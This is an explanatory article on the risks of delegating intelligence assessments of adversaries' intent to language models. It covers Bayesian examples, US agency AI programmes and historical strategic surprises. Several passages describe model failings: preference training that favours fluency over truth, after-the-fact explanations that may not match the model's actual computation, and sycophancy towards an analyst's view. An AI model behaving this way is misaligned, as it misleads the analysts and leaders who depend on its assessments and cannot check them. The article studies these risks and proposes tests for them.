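# Risks of delegating the assessment of an adversary's intent to language models

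## What does assessing an adversary's intent involve, and how much of it is given to language models?

Assessing intent means judging what an adversary intends to do, rather than what it can do. Intelligence services make these judgements about foreign governments and armed groups for leaders, who must decide whether to mobilise, negotiate, warn an ally or do nothing. A wrong judgement can lead to strategic surprise, a major move by an adversary that its victim did not expect or prepare for, often despite warning signs. Researchers have long attributed such surprises to three errors: assuming the other side reasons as we do, preferring a compelling story to a likely one, and settling on an explanation too early.

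Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do part of this work. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the CIA and Britain's MI6 were using AI in 2024, and that the CIA expects to have AI "co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. How much this matters depends on which parts of the job the models take over.

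### Capability and intent

An adversary's capability is mostly physical, made up of things like tanks, missile silos and fuel depots that take years to build and that satellites can photograph. Its intent exists in the minds of a few people, who know that others are trying to discover it.

In an interview reported by PBS News in *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (2026), the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, made claims of both sorts. He said that US intelligence knows exactly what Iran is doing with its nuclear programme, which is a claim about present activity that sensors and spies can observe. His forecast that Russia won't end the war this winter concerns a choice that the Russian government has yet to make or may still reverse. Ratcliffe added that he does not trust the word of the leaders of America's main adversaries, which leaves him without the most direct evidence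 of what they want.

Leaders hide their intentions, sometimes from their own generals. They also fake them, for example by using an exercise to cover preparations for an invasion, or by assembling an apparent invasion force as a bluff to win concessions. In these cases there is a plan to discover, but often the leader hasn't decided what to do. A leader may mass troops to keep an option open and decide only after seeing how the other side responds. Until then, analysts can't learn the decision even from stolen documents. Analysts use "secret" for a fact that somebody is concealing and "mystery" for a question that nobody can yet answer. Intent can be either, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

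An adversary can reverse even a firm decision the night before acting on it, so an assessment that was right when it was made may later be wrong. The assessment can also cause the reversal. If State B mobilises in response to a warning and State A then calls off its attack, the warning looks like a false alarm.

States have to judge an adversary's intent as well as its capability, and they have to do it from indirect evidence. Most armies can do far more harm than they ever attempt, so a state that planned against capability alone would have to treat every exercise on its border as an attack. That would exhaust its reserves and might provoke the war it feared.

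### How evidence should change the judgement

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how far a piece of evidence ought to move a belief. It needs a list of hypotheses, a starting probability for each, and an estimate of how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(E) is the overall probability of seeing the evidence. It is the sum, across all the hypotheses, of each one's starting probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis.

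In an invented case, State A masses troops near its border with State B, whose analysts consider three explanations: an exercise, a bluff to extract concessions, and an attack. Based on past behaviour, they assign these initial probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. They then receive one report of large troop movements towards the border and another of field hospitals going up and blood supplies arriving.

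| | Exercise | Bluff | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability of troop movements under each hypothesis | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Result after troop movements alone | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability of hospitals and blood under each hypothesis | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Result after hospitals and blood alone | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.52 |

For the troop movements, the products are 0.63, 0.18 and 0.095, which add up to 0.905. The probability of an attack is therefore 0.095 ÷ 0.905, or about 10%, almost unchanged. The movements look alarming, but the analysts learn almost nothing from them about the adversary's intent, because an exercise or a bluff would involve them too.

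For the hospitals and blood, the products are 0.035, 0.02 and 0.06, which add up to 0.115, so the probability of attack is 0.06 ÷ 0.115, or about 52%. An army on exercise has little use for large stocks of blood, and because stored red cells keep for only about six weeks, armies don't ship them forward long in advance. Evidence is called diagnostic when it is much more probable under one hypothesis than under its rivals, and this evidence is twelve times as probable under attack as under exercise. If the two reports are independent under each hypothesis, together they give a probability of attack of about 54%, so the troop movements add almost nothing to the evidence from the hospitals and blood.

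Choosing the probabilities is harder than doing the arithmetic, and the result depends heavily on them. If the analysts had given attack a starting probability of 0.02 and divided the rest between exercise and bluff in the same proportion as before, the hospitals would have raised the probability of attack to only about 17%. The result also depends on how likely State A would be to put up field hospitals as part of a bluff, which it would have good reason to do if it knew that its neighbour watches for them. Raising that probability from 0.10 to 0.50, while keeping the original starting probabilities, lowers the probability of attack from 52% to about 31% and makes bluff the leading explanation at 51%. This estimate is a guess about how State A's leaders think, so knowledge of the particular adversary matters more than skill with the formula. An analyst who assumes that State A thinks as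 State B does will get the estimate wrong.

Few analysts write out these calculations, but the rule still gives a standard for judging what they write. Strongly worded claims should rest on diagnostic evidence, and the conclusion should change when that evidence is added or removed.

### How a language model produces an assessment

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, repeating this more than a thousand times to write a thousand-word assessment.

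Developers set the numbers in stages. They begin with an enormous collection of text and adjust the numbers until the model gives high probability to the token that actually came next. A model can better predict the next line of a military history if it has some internal representation of geography, supply and the habits of governments, and models acquire a good deal of this during training.

Developers then train the language model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they like better. Developers typically train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. A rater can quickly see whether an answer is clear, well organised and polite. Checking whether it is true takes longer, and may be impossible if the claim concerns a foreign leader's plans. The training therefore favours clarity,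 organisation and politeness more strongly than truth.

Developers also train newer models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and these models write out long reasoning before giving a final answer. This has made them much better at such problems. But a prediction about whether State A will attack can be checked only after the event, and there are few historical cases to train on.

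The result is fluent text, which is easy to read and understand whether or not it is true. "We assess with moderate confidence that State A is conducting an exercise" is a stock sentence of intelligence writing, and a model can generate the same sentence from a prompt that contains forty reports or from one that contains none. With the forty reports, the computation may well have been sensitive to the evidence about the hospitals and the blood, but a reader can't tell from the sentence whether it was.

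Finished human assessments have the same defect. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the finished document doesn't include the alternative hypotheses the analyst considered or the source biases the analyst weighed. But a supervisor can ask the analyst about them. A model will also explain its answer on request, but the explanation is more text generated by the same process. It may not match the computation that produced the answer. The article argues that well-designed AI tools let analysts record each step of their work and deliver a searchable, auditable log instead of a bare summary. That would improve on current practice, provided the logged steps are the ones that produced the judgement.

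A more direct check is to change the evidence and see whether the model's answer changes. With both reports in the file, the probability of attack in the border case should be about 54%. Without the lines about hospitals and blood, it should drop to about 10%. If the model's answer stays the same, that evidence did not affect it, however carefully its paragraphs seem to weigh the considerations.

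### Degrees of delegation

In September 2026 the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published *AI and Expertise*, an essay by a counterintelligence analyst who uses the pen name William Martin. Martin describes intelligence at its most basic as decision-makers delegating their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's foreign policy deliberations, so the service recruits a source with access to them. A military planner cannot inspect the enemy's missiles in person, so satellites photograph them. On this description, an analyst who hands work to a language model is delegating a second time, on behalf of a policymaker who may not know it.

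The amount of this work given to language models can vary a great deal. A model can translate and summarise incoming material, propose hypotheses about what it means, draft the judgement, or supply the probability.

Intelligence agencies already routinely automate translation and summary. A June 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes a National Security Agency (NSA) programme that automates speaker identification and translation across more than 90 languages. Analysts use it to sort millions of intercepted foreign communications and read only the relevant fraction. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarise open sources, such as news and social media, and lets analysts question a chatbot. The NSA wants to go further. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, quotes the agency's cybersecurity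 chief as saying that tasks which now take days or weeks will go "much faster".

Summarizing reports is probably just clerical help most of the time, but it can determine the judgment about intent even when nobody asks the model for one, because the analyst sees only what the summary includes. If a model condenses forty reports on State A into a page and leaves out one line about blood supplies, the analyst works from the troop movements alone and puts the probability of attack at 10%.

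The closest use to intent assessment is a CIA chatbot that simulates foreign presidents and prime ministers. GZERO Media's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* reports that analysts talk with it on various topics to understand how the leaders think, and that its development took about two years. The chatbot could be a valuable source of hypotheses. For example, an analyst who has considered only an exercise or an attack might realize that the adversary could be bluffing. The risk is in treating its replies as evidence, since it will produce an answer even if the real leader has not decided what to do.

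Models can also help test hypotheses that people propose. Another opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, from May 2026, argues that AI tools can now check conclusions against rival hypotheses and contrary reports at scale, a duty that has long been slow work for analysts. The piece does not report any trial of such tools on real assessments.

The CIA plans to use AI to help with drafting next. In a speech on 9 April 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI coworkers would help analysts "draft key judgments", edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards of analysis. Government Executive reported in *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) that Ellis also said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". These statements are hard to reconcile, because wording the key judgements is a large share of the thinking. They are the conclusions at the head of an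 assessment, and often the only part a busy reader takes in. US analytic standards define "roughly even chance" as 45–55% and "likely" as 55–80%. In the hospital example, the estimated chance of an attack by State A is 52%. If the AI's draft calls the attack "likely", it overstates that estimate, and the analyst has to notice the error.

Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor describes the report as written without human involvement, while Government Executive says only that AI generated it, and doesn't give its subject or say how it was reviewed. A report that counts ship movements would be very different from one on what a foreign president wants. The June article in The Cipher Brief suggests that automation has gone furthest with the first kind. It says some AI-generated products in geospatial intelligence,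 the analysis of imagery and location data, reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, whereas rigorous analytic work is harder to speed up. Roughly speaking, the assessment of capability is being automated sooner than the assessment of intent.

Neither Ellis's reported remarks nor Ratcliffe's speech on technology that June describes a model supplying the probability itself. The same June article attributes to Ellis several questions that it treats as still open, including what level of confidence should accompany machine-generated insights. Models may start supplying probabilities before long. Ellis expects the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade, with officers managing teams of AI agents, and an agent that works through a whole question will presumably estimate a likelihood along the way.

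Nearly all of this comes from American officials describing their own programmes, or from commentators sympathetic to them. Ratcliffe gave his speech at a conference held by Amazon Web Services, which supplies computing to government. Such statements are decent evidence of what the agencies want to do, but much weaker evidence of what analysts actually do. Analysts could be using language models more than the announcements suggest, or much less.

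### Who answers for the judgement

On paper, people remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI. The most specific rules are in *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Under it, staff are accountable for that analysis and must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace a model's findings. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for instance with a watermark, unless security or the protection of sources prevents it. Most of the directive does not cover free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

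MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data, AI Services Guidelines* describes a related standard on how intelligence officers should cite AI-generated reports and services. Readers can learn from a citation that a model was involved, but not whether it translated a radio intercept or chose the word "likely" to express a judgment of probability.

The directive's basis has since become uncertain. It builds on National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024 under President Biden, and takes its minimum risk practices from that memorandum and a companion framework. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance". An accompanying White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the Biden memorandum outdated and a burden on AI adoption. The new memorandum does not mention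 ICD 505 by name. It gives officials 90 days to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and then requires intelligence agencies to make their own rules consistent with that policy.

The new memorandum mainly emphasizes speed, directing agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and robust and orders standard methods for testing them. Its section on accountability makes commanders and agency heads answerable for specific obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy. Nothing in it deals with who is accountable for misreading an adversary.

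Ratcliffe (2026) is open about this trade-off. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, he said the CIA will take "smart risks" and correct course as it goes, because no approach is free of risk. He also said that "only people can decide which path to follow". That promise covers the decision but not the assessment behind it, so a president could still choose freely between mobilising and waiting on the basis of a 10% estimate that originated in a model's summary. Analysts' right to reject a model's finding, even if it survives the new policy, only partly solves this problem. They need a reason to doubt the finding before they use that right, but those who have read only the summary will not know about the blood supplies, and automation bias (accepting a machine's output in place of one's own checking) makes them less likely to look further.

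## Why have states been surprised by adversaries they were watching?

Most of the famous victims of strategic surprise were watching the adversary that attacked them. In 1941 the US Navy was tracking Japan's aircraft carriers, and in 1973 Israeli intelligence was focused mainly on the Egyptian and Syrian armies. Both countries had reports that, in retrospect, seem to point to the coming attacks. Many researchers blame the way analysts interpreted such reports. Others think the reports were too vague to act on, or that leaders heard good warnings and ignored them.

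### Signals, noise and expectations

In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished clues to an adversary's intentions (signals) from the irrelevant or misleading reports around them (noise). In 1941 several American agencies each held some of the signals. Other reports pointed to a Japanese advance south or into Siberia, and secrecy rules kept some material from people who could have used it.

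*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes the last two weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor. On 27 November the Navy warned its commanders of a possible "sudden aggressive move in any direction", but naval analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to attack Malaya. The Navy did not pass the warning to Army intelligence in Hawaii. The Japanese fleet sailed in radio silence while shore stations sent false radio traffic, and an American intelligence officer assumed the carriers were still in home waters. About an hour before the attack, radar operators on Oahu detected a large group of aircraft. The duty officer took them for American B-17 bombers and told the operators to disregard them.

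The US Navy knew that Japan might attack Pearl Harbor. A senior admiral in Hawaii had written in December 1940 that Japan would probably open a war with an air strike there, and American war games had begun the same way. But the Navy did not expect an attack on the particular Sunday it came, so each clue had a more ordinary explanation. The foreword to Wohlstetter's book blames a "poverty of expectations", meaning that planners dwell on a few familiar dangers instead of the likely ones. That can't be quite right for Pearl Harbor, because the Navy had already considered such an attack.

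Analysts keep expectations despite contrary evidence because single reports rarely contradict them outright. An analyst who expects a military exercise can read each troop movement as part of it, without ever asking how probable the whole series would be if no attack were coming. In a 1976 book on misperception, the political scientist Robert Jervis described this habit of fitting new information to old beliefs.

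Hiring better experts does not reliably prevent such surprises. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, indicates that experts make the same mistakes as everyone else. Their mistakes can do more harm because both they and their readers have more confidence in the conclusions. Heuer's best-known remedy, analysis of competing hypotheses, requires the analyst to score each item of evidence against several explanations.

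### Mirror-imaging: Cuba in 1962

Mirror-imaging means assuming that an adversary weighs goals, drawbacks and risks as the assessor would. The standard example is a US estimate of 19 September 1962 on the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. The analysts knew that Soviet deliveries had accelerated steeply and were strengthening Cuba's air and coastal defences. They had no report that the Soviet Union had decided to send nuclear missiles, or that any were on the way.

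In *SNIE 85-3-62 on Soviet Buildup* (1962), American intelligence analysts concluded that the Soviet build-up in Cuba was meant to protect Fidel Castro's government from the United States. They acknowledged that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but judged that basing them there would be "incompatible" with Soviet practice and policy. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

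The American analysts argued that a missile base might provoke an American invasion, that the Soviet leaders knew this, and that they would avoid the risk because they had avoided risks of that size before. The analysts were wrong about what the Soviet leaders believed. A CIA (1964) study of the build-up refers to a companion paper on why the Soviet Union had estimated that the venture carried only a low degree of risk. The analysts had judged their own government's mood correctly and assumed that Nikita Khrushchev judged it the same way.

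Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimate, rejected the charge that his analysts had ignored the Soviet point of view. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) writes that his Soviet experts had tried to reason as the Soviet leaders did, but missed the decision because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". That is still mirror-imaging, but a subtler kind than forgetting that the other side is Communist. American analysts learned how angry Americans were about Cuba by living among them, while Khrushchev had to learn it from reports. Kent speculates that Moscow trusted stolen documents over its embassy's account of what Americans were openly saying.

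Kent had his own record to defend, but his point about the missing evidence is strong. Observers in Cuba produced more than a thousand reports in the six months before the photographs. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that could be related to offensive missiles. Kent thought two or three of those should have made the analysts reconsider, but none of them was available by 19 September. With so little direct evidence, the analysts could hardly have predicted the missiles with confidence. Even so, they could have been less sure that the missiles would not come, given how much the Soviet Union stood to gain and how little the analysts knew about its view of American resolve.

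Imitating an adversary is difficult even for people who know its ideology well. Kent describes an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin staff and recruited former Communists to it. They soon produced flawless Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, but Kent thought Khrushchev would have ignored them. The CIA's chatbot that simulates foreign leaders could fail in the same way, by giving answers that fit a leader's published doctrine and speeches but not the leader's own thinking.

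### The plausible story: Iraq in 2002

Plausible-story bias means judging an account likely because it is coherent and detailed. It can produce a false alarm as easily as a missed attack. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had continued its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes in defiance of the United Nations. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) recount in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that the analysts relied on Saddam Hussein's past use of such weapons, his earlier deceptions and his repeated obstruction of inspectors. American forces searched the country after the 2003 invasion and found no such programme.

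Analysts' beliefs about Iraq's weapons supported one another. Saddam had used chemical weapons, so they assumed he valued them. He obstructed inspectors, so they assumed he had something to hide. If the inspectors found nothing, analysts took that as a sign of how well he hid it. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball added vivid details about mobile germ-weapon laboratories, and later admitted he had made them up.

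Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors was much weaker evidence of active programmes than it seemed, because a ruler without weapons might obstruct inspectors too. He might fear that they were spies, or want a hostile neighbour to stay unsure of what he had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts started out 80% sure that Iraq had active programmes, and put the chance of obstruction at 90% if it did and 60% if it did not. Seeing obstruction should have raised their estimate only to about 86%, so nearly all of their confidence would have come from their starting assumption.

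UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles. If they had a 60% chance of finding something had weapons programmes existed, then finding nothing should have lowered the estimated probability of such programmes from 86% to about 71%. An analyst who attributes every empty warehouse to good concealment never makes that correction, because no failed search can then count as evidence against the programmes.

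Even an estimate of 71% would have favoured the wrong conclusion. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) cites Jervis's objection to judging an assessment by its outcome alone, since good reasons can lead to a wrong answer. That is partly what happened with Iraq, where Saddam's record made suspicion reasonable. The analysts' mistake was to treat that suspicion as nearly a fact, and to present evidence that fitted several explanations as if it supported only one.

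### Premature closure and deception: Israel in 1973

Premature closure means settling on one explanation before considering and testing the alternatives. Before the Yom Kippur War, Israeli intelligence had settled on what it called "the Concept". Copple describes this as an informal checklist, which held that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep into Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking back as deeply. Egypt did not have enough of either, so Israeli intelligence concluded that it would not attack.

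The Concept had some basis. Egypt's military doctrine, modelled on the Soviet one, called for opening a war with a large bombing campaign against the enemy's air force, so Israeli intelligence watched Egyptian airfields for signs of one. But the Egyptians had decided that their air force would suffer unacceptable losses in such a campaign, and planned instead to send ground forces across the Suez Canal. Because the Israelis had relied on the Concept to decide where to look, quiet airfields seemed to confirm that there would be no war, though under Egypt's actual plan they were weak evidence of that.

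By early October 1973, Israel knew that large Egyptian forces were at the Suez Canal and that Egypt had called up reservists. Its analysts concluded that this was the annual exercise. They believed Egypt could not attack in the way they expected, and inferred that it would not attack at all. In a footnote to *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) says that officials in this case disregarded warning indicators that contradicted finished assessments playing down the possibility of war, and that they did so because of the contradiction.

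American intelligence reinforced Israel's mistaken belief that the movements were an exercise. Bar (2025), a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, writes in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* that the Americans accepted the Israeli view and passed it back to Israel, where it looked like confirmation. Agreement between two agencies adds little evidence if one took its view from the other.

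Egypt had worked to make its build-up look like an exercise. From the late 1960s, according to Copple, it held yearly exercises near the canal that simulated an invasion of Israel. As these ended without a war, Israeli analysts learned to treat the next build-up as routine. About a week before the attack, Egypt announced that it was mobilising reservists for that year's exercise, and on 4 October it announced the release of 20,000 of them.

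Bayes' rule shows why this deception works. Suppose that after several uneventful years the analysts put the chance of an attack at 5% and the chance of an exercise at 95%. Troop movements that are equally probable in both cases leave the 5% unchanged. The analysts then hear an announcement that reservists are going home. If they think the probability of this announcement is 0.5 during an exercise and only 0.05 before an attack, their estimate of the chance of an attack drops to about 0.5%. But an attacker who knows that Israel is watching has good reason to make the same announcement. If the analysts allow for that and raise the probability of the announcement before an attack to 0.4, their estimate drops only to about 4%.

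Israel's plans relied on 48 hours' notice to call up its reserves, so Egypt needed only to create enough doubt to delay that decision by two days. Creating that doubt was much easier than making Israel certain of peace. On 5 October 1973 Israel's commanders realised that this was not another Egyptian exercise. They ordered a partial call-up the next morning, and the war began that day.

A deceiver benefits most from evidence that the victim trusts and that is easy to fake. Field hospitals are better evidence than announcements because they cost more, while an announcement costs almost nothing. Copple counts the field hospitals that Russia set up near the Ukrainian border in February 2022 as a tactical warning of the invasion.

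### The same assumptions in 2023

Fifty years later, Israel again knew a great deal about the adversary that surprised it. More than a year before the attack of 7 October 2023, it had obtained Hamas's plan for a large assault from Gaza, code-named Jericho Wall. Copple reports that Israeli officials dismissed the plan as "aspirational". They assumed it was beyond Hamas's abilities and that Israel's likely response made it implausible, without asking what Hamas believed it could gain. Their reasoning combined mirror-imaging with premature closure. Findings from the Israeli military's own investigations, released in February 2025, likewise describe a long-standing belief that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war.

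Bar distinguishes situational surprises, where a known threat acts at a time or in a way that seemed improbable, from fundamental ones, which nobody had considered. He calls the 7 October attack a situational surprise "in the guise of" a fundamental one, and cites Israel's fast recovery as evidence. Its services knew enough about Hamas and Hezbollah to go on the offensive soon afterwards, but their detailed knowledge of people and places had contributed too little to their judgement of what Hamas meant to do.

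After the surprise of 1973, Israel's Agranat Commission recommended making more room for dissent in intelligence analysis, and the services developed a devil's advocate system to challenge the prevailing view. The reforms did not prevent the surprise of 2023, though that doesn't show they were useless, since they may have averted others. The failure fits Betts's main argument that organisational reform cannot eliminate intelligence failure, because evidence stays ambiguous, reforms decay, and remedies create new problems while solving old ones. Devil's advocacy, for example, is easy to discount when it comes from an official whose job is to disagree.

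### Were the warnings good enough, and did anyone listen?

The three errors are all errors of analysis, but some scholars think the collectors of intelligence deserve more of the blame. Ariel Levite compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers had learned the target and approximate date of the next Japanese attack. The Navy believed the warning and laid an ambush. Levite argues that the Americans were surprised at Pearl Harbor because they lacked information of this quality.

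Erik Dahl makes the related argument that general warnings about a dangerous adversary rarely lead to action, and that preventing an attack takes precise tactical intelligence and leaders willing to use it. The Cuban case supports both authors to some extent. Kent's analysts had no precise report by 19 September, and officials in Washington didn't need a subtle theory of Khrushchev's thinking once the photographs arrived. The October 2023 attack is harder for them to explain, because Israel had a copy of the attack plan, which was about as specific as intelligence gets apart from the missing date.

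In *Surprise Attack*, Betts argues that surprise attacks succeed mainly because political leaders disbelieve warnings, rather than because intelligence services fail to give them. A recent example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. American intelligence forecast the invasion in detail, and the White House accepted the forecast. France and Germany did not, partly because America had been wrong about Iraq nearly twenty years earlier. Ikani reports that the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

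Splitting "failure" into parts makes these accounts easier to compare. Ikani scores warnings on whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether leaders took it seriously. Each of these three dimensions has five grades, from complete failure to full success. A warning can count as a full success even if the attack goes ahead, as long as leaders received it in time, understood it and considered what to do. Ikani applies the scheme to three cases.

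| Case | Analysis | Communication | Leaders' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| The EU before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

The Crimean case is the closest to assessing an adversary's intent. The EU's delegation in Moscow warned in October 2013 that Russia might use Crimea to retaliate if Ukraine signed an agreement with the EU, and its consulate in Crimea later reported troop movements. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers repeated the warning to their colleagues, who dismissed them as hawks on Russia, so better analysis would probably have changed little. In the American case, by contrast, analysts had identified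 the Russian hackers by 2015, but the warning took about a year to reach senior people at the White House and the Democratic Party.

Ikani assigned the grades from 23 public records and chose the cases to illustrate the scheme, so the table can't show which kind of failure is most common. It does show that the different kinds can occur separately. For example, a language model that improved the analysis would not have helped when an FBI agent telephoned the Democratic National Committee in 2015 and was transferred to a help desk.

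### Missed attacks and false alarms

Surprise is damaging, but warning more often is a poor way to prevent it. Kent called this the "worst case" estimate, in which analysts list everything the adversary could do and say that it may do all of it. This protects the analysts from blame, but their readers either stop listening or take drastic action for no reason.

Suppose that mobilising causes State B one unit of loss, and that being mobilised would prevent 20 units of loss if State A attacked. Mobilising is worthwhile whenever the probability of attack is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. The troop movements in the earlier border case suggested a probability of 10%, so State B should mobilise. But if its 10% estimates are well calibrated, meaning that attacks follow one time in ten, nine out of ten of these mobilisations will turn out to be unnecessary, and the government will seem to be panicking even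 though it is deciding correctly.

When an expected attack doesn't come, leaders wrongly learn to discount later warnings. According to Betts's notes, the Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, who had taken the danger seriously, lost credibility. He later complained that he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers, and so he failed to persuade his colleagues when he was right. Betts's source for this was Michael Handel, a historian of the war.

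Mobilising may also make war more likely. Ikani cites Handel's finding that Israeli leaders hesitated in October 1973 because a call-up could encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war and damage Israel's economy. The greater these harms, the more probable an attack must be to justify mobilising.

Waiting is also risky. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a paper on Pearl Harbor, models an analyst who must choose between alerting a leader now and waiting to learn more. More evidence would make the warning more accurate, but the warning could then come too late to be useful, as Israel's did on 5 October.

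Leaders and analysts face different incentives. A former US intelligence officer argues in The Cipher Brief that a leader who acts on a false warning suffers visible personal consequences, whereas the blame for failing to act on a true one is shared with predecessors, colleagues and institutions. This gives leaders a reason to wait. Analysts who expect an inquiry after every surprise are instead tempted to warn too readily, as Kent describes. If language models make warnings easier to draft, there will presumably be more of them, and leaders will have more reason to discount each one.

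Counting correct predictions is not enough to judge a forecaster. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues told him war was coming, and every year he denied it. He said he was "only wrong twice." That made him right about 96% of the time, but the two wars he failed to predict were the world wars.

### Learning only from failures

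Nearly every case above is famous because it went badly. Someone who studies only failures will find warning signs before each one, but won't learn how often the same signs appeared and nothing followed. Kent says the reports from Cuba contained items to "support or destroy almost any hypothesis". An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the right eight from a thousand.

Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, tried to test whether warning signs are always present before a failure. They used declassified US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979, about 14,000 on Afghanistan and 31,000 on Iran after removing unusable ones. The period ends with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the fall of the Shah of Iran, which many people consider intelligence failures. The researchers treated the quiet years of the early and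 mid-1970s as successes, since analysts had rightly not predicted a disaster.

Software converted each cable into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that cables with similar meanings got similar lists. To look for individual signals, the researchers divided the cables into overlapping 90-day periods and flagged those unlike the others from the same period. They repeated this with nine combinations of settings and kept the cables flagged by at least three. To look for patterns across many cables, they averaged the numbers for each 30-day period and searched for abrupt shifts in the average or in how much the cables varied around it.

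Unusual cables were slightly more frequent in the first half of the period, when nothing comparable to the crises happened, and they did not cluster before the crises. Abrupt shifts became more common as the crises approached, but they were no more dramatic than earlier ones. Kern and colleagues conclude that warning signs are not always available before a failure.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the method allows, because an unusual cable isn't necessarily a diagnostic one. One of the strongest outliers concerned trade in dried apricots. Many of the unusual cables from late 1979 gave optimistic assessments of Soviet restraint and would have misled analysts who relied on them. The software could also have missed a decisive report written in routine language. The researchers had only diplomatic cables, not the intercepts and photographs that intelligence analysts would have seen,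 and they ran no tests of statistical significance. Their study is decent evidence that warnings did not stand out from the ordinary traffic, but we can learn much less from it about whether useful evidence was there.

The flagged cables from years without a crisis may be the most instructive. Some from 1974 and 1975 described the weakness of Afghanistan's government and growing Soviet influence over its army. Others from 1973 and 1976 reported student protests and labour unrest in Iran. Neither government fell at the time, so the analysts who declined to raise the alarm were right. If the governments had fallen then, historians would now cite those cables as missed warnings.

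All three errors are hard to study for the same reason. Case studies of failure can show that an assumption misled analysts on one occasion, but not how often it does so or whether analysts without it would do better. The belief that Soviet leaders were cautious misled Kent's analysts in 1962, but he says that similar reasoning about foreign governments had given correct estimates in hundreds of cases. Kern and colleagues suggest a forward-looking experiment in which one group labels the signals in advance, another judges the same material without the labels, and researchers compare the results. They are unsure whether it is feasible with human analysts. A version of it is fairly easy with language models, because an experimenter can give a model the same file hundreds of times and change one line.

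## Do language models assume that an adversary reasons as they do?

Experimenters who test a language model for mirror-imaging first have to decide whose outlook it might be attributing to the adversary. The American analysts who misjudged Khrushchev in 1962 shared a country and a government, so it is fairly clear whose outlook they attributed to him. A language model has no such background because its developers built it from other people's writing and preferences, and it could err in at least four directions.

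### Four things a model could project

A model might assume that the adversary shares its own trained values. If the human raters who shaped it liked calm, cooperative advice, it may come to expect foreign leaders to look for a compromise too. Or it might assume that the adversary has the outlook most common in its training text, much of which is in English. It might also adopt its user's outlook, so that when an analyst's questions assume State A is bluffing, the model concludes that it is. This would be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the view its user appears to hold. Or it might expect everyone to behave as economics textbooks describe, working out the payoff of each option and choosing the best.

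If a model predicts that State A won't attack, the cause could be the model's own preference for restraint, a Western idea of what is worth fighting for, the wording of the question, or the poor expected payoff of an attack. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to hold the evidence fixed and change one other thing at a time.

| What the model may project | What the experimenter changes | Sign of projection |
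|---|---|---|
| Its trained values | The model | Each model's forecasts lean towards the action it would choose itself |
| The outlook of its training text | The adversary's country and culture | Forecasts are accurate for familiar countries and err towards their habits elsewhere |
| Its user's outlook | The opinion that the user expresses | Forecasts follow the user |
| Textbook rationality | The payoffs, so that the best move on paper differs from what people usually do | Forecasts follow the calculation |

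The tests for culture and for textbook rationality need a record of what real people did. The other two tests can show that a model projects something onto an adversary, but not that the projection made its forecasts worse, because assuming that an adversary reasons like the model is harmless when the assumption is correct.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

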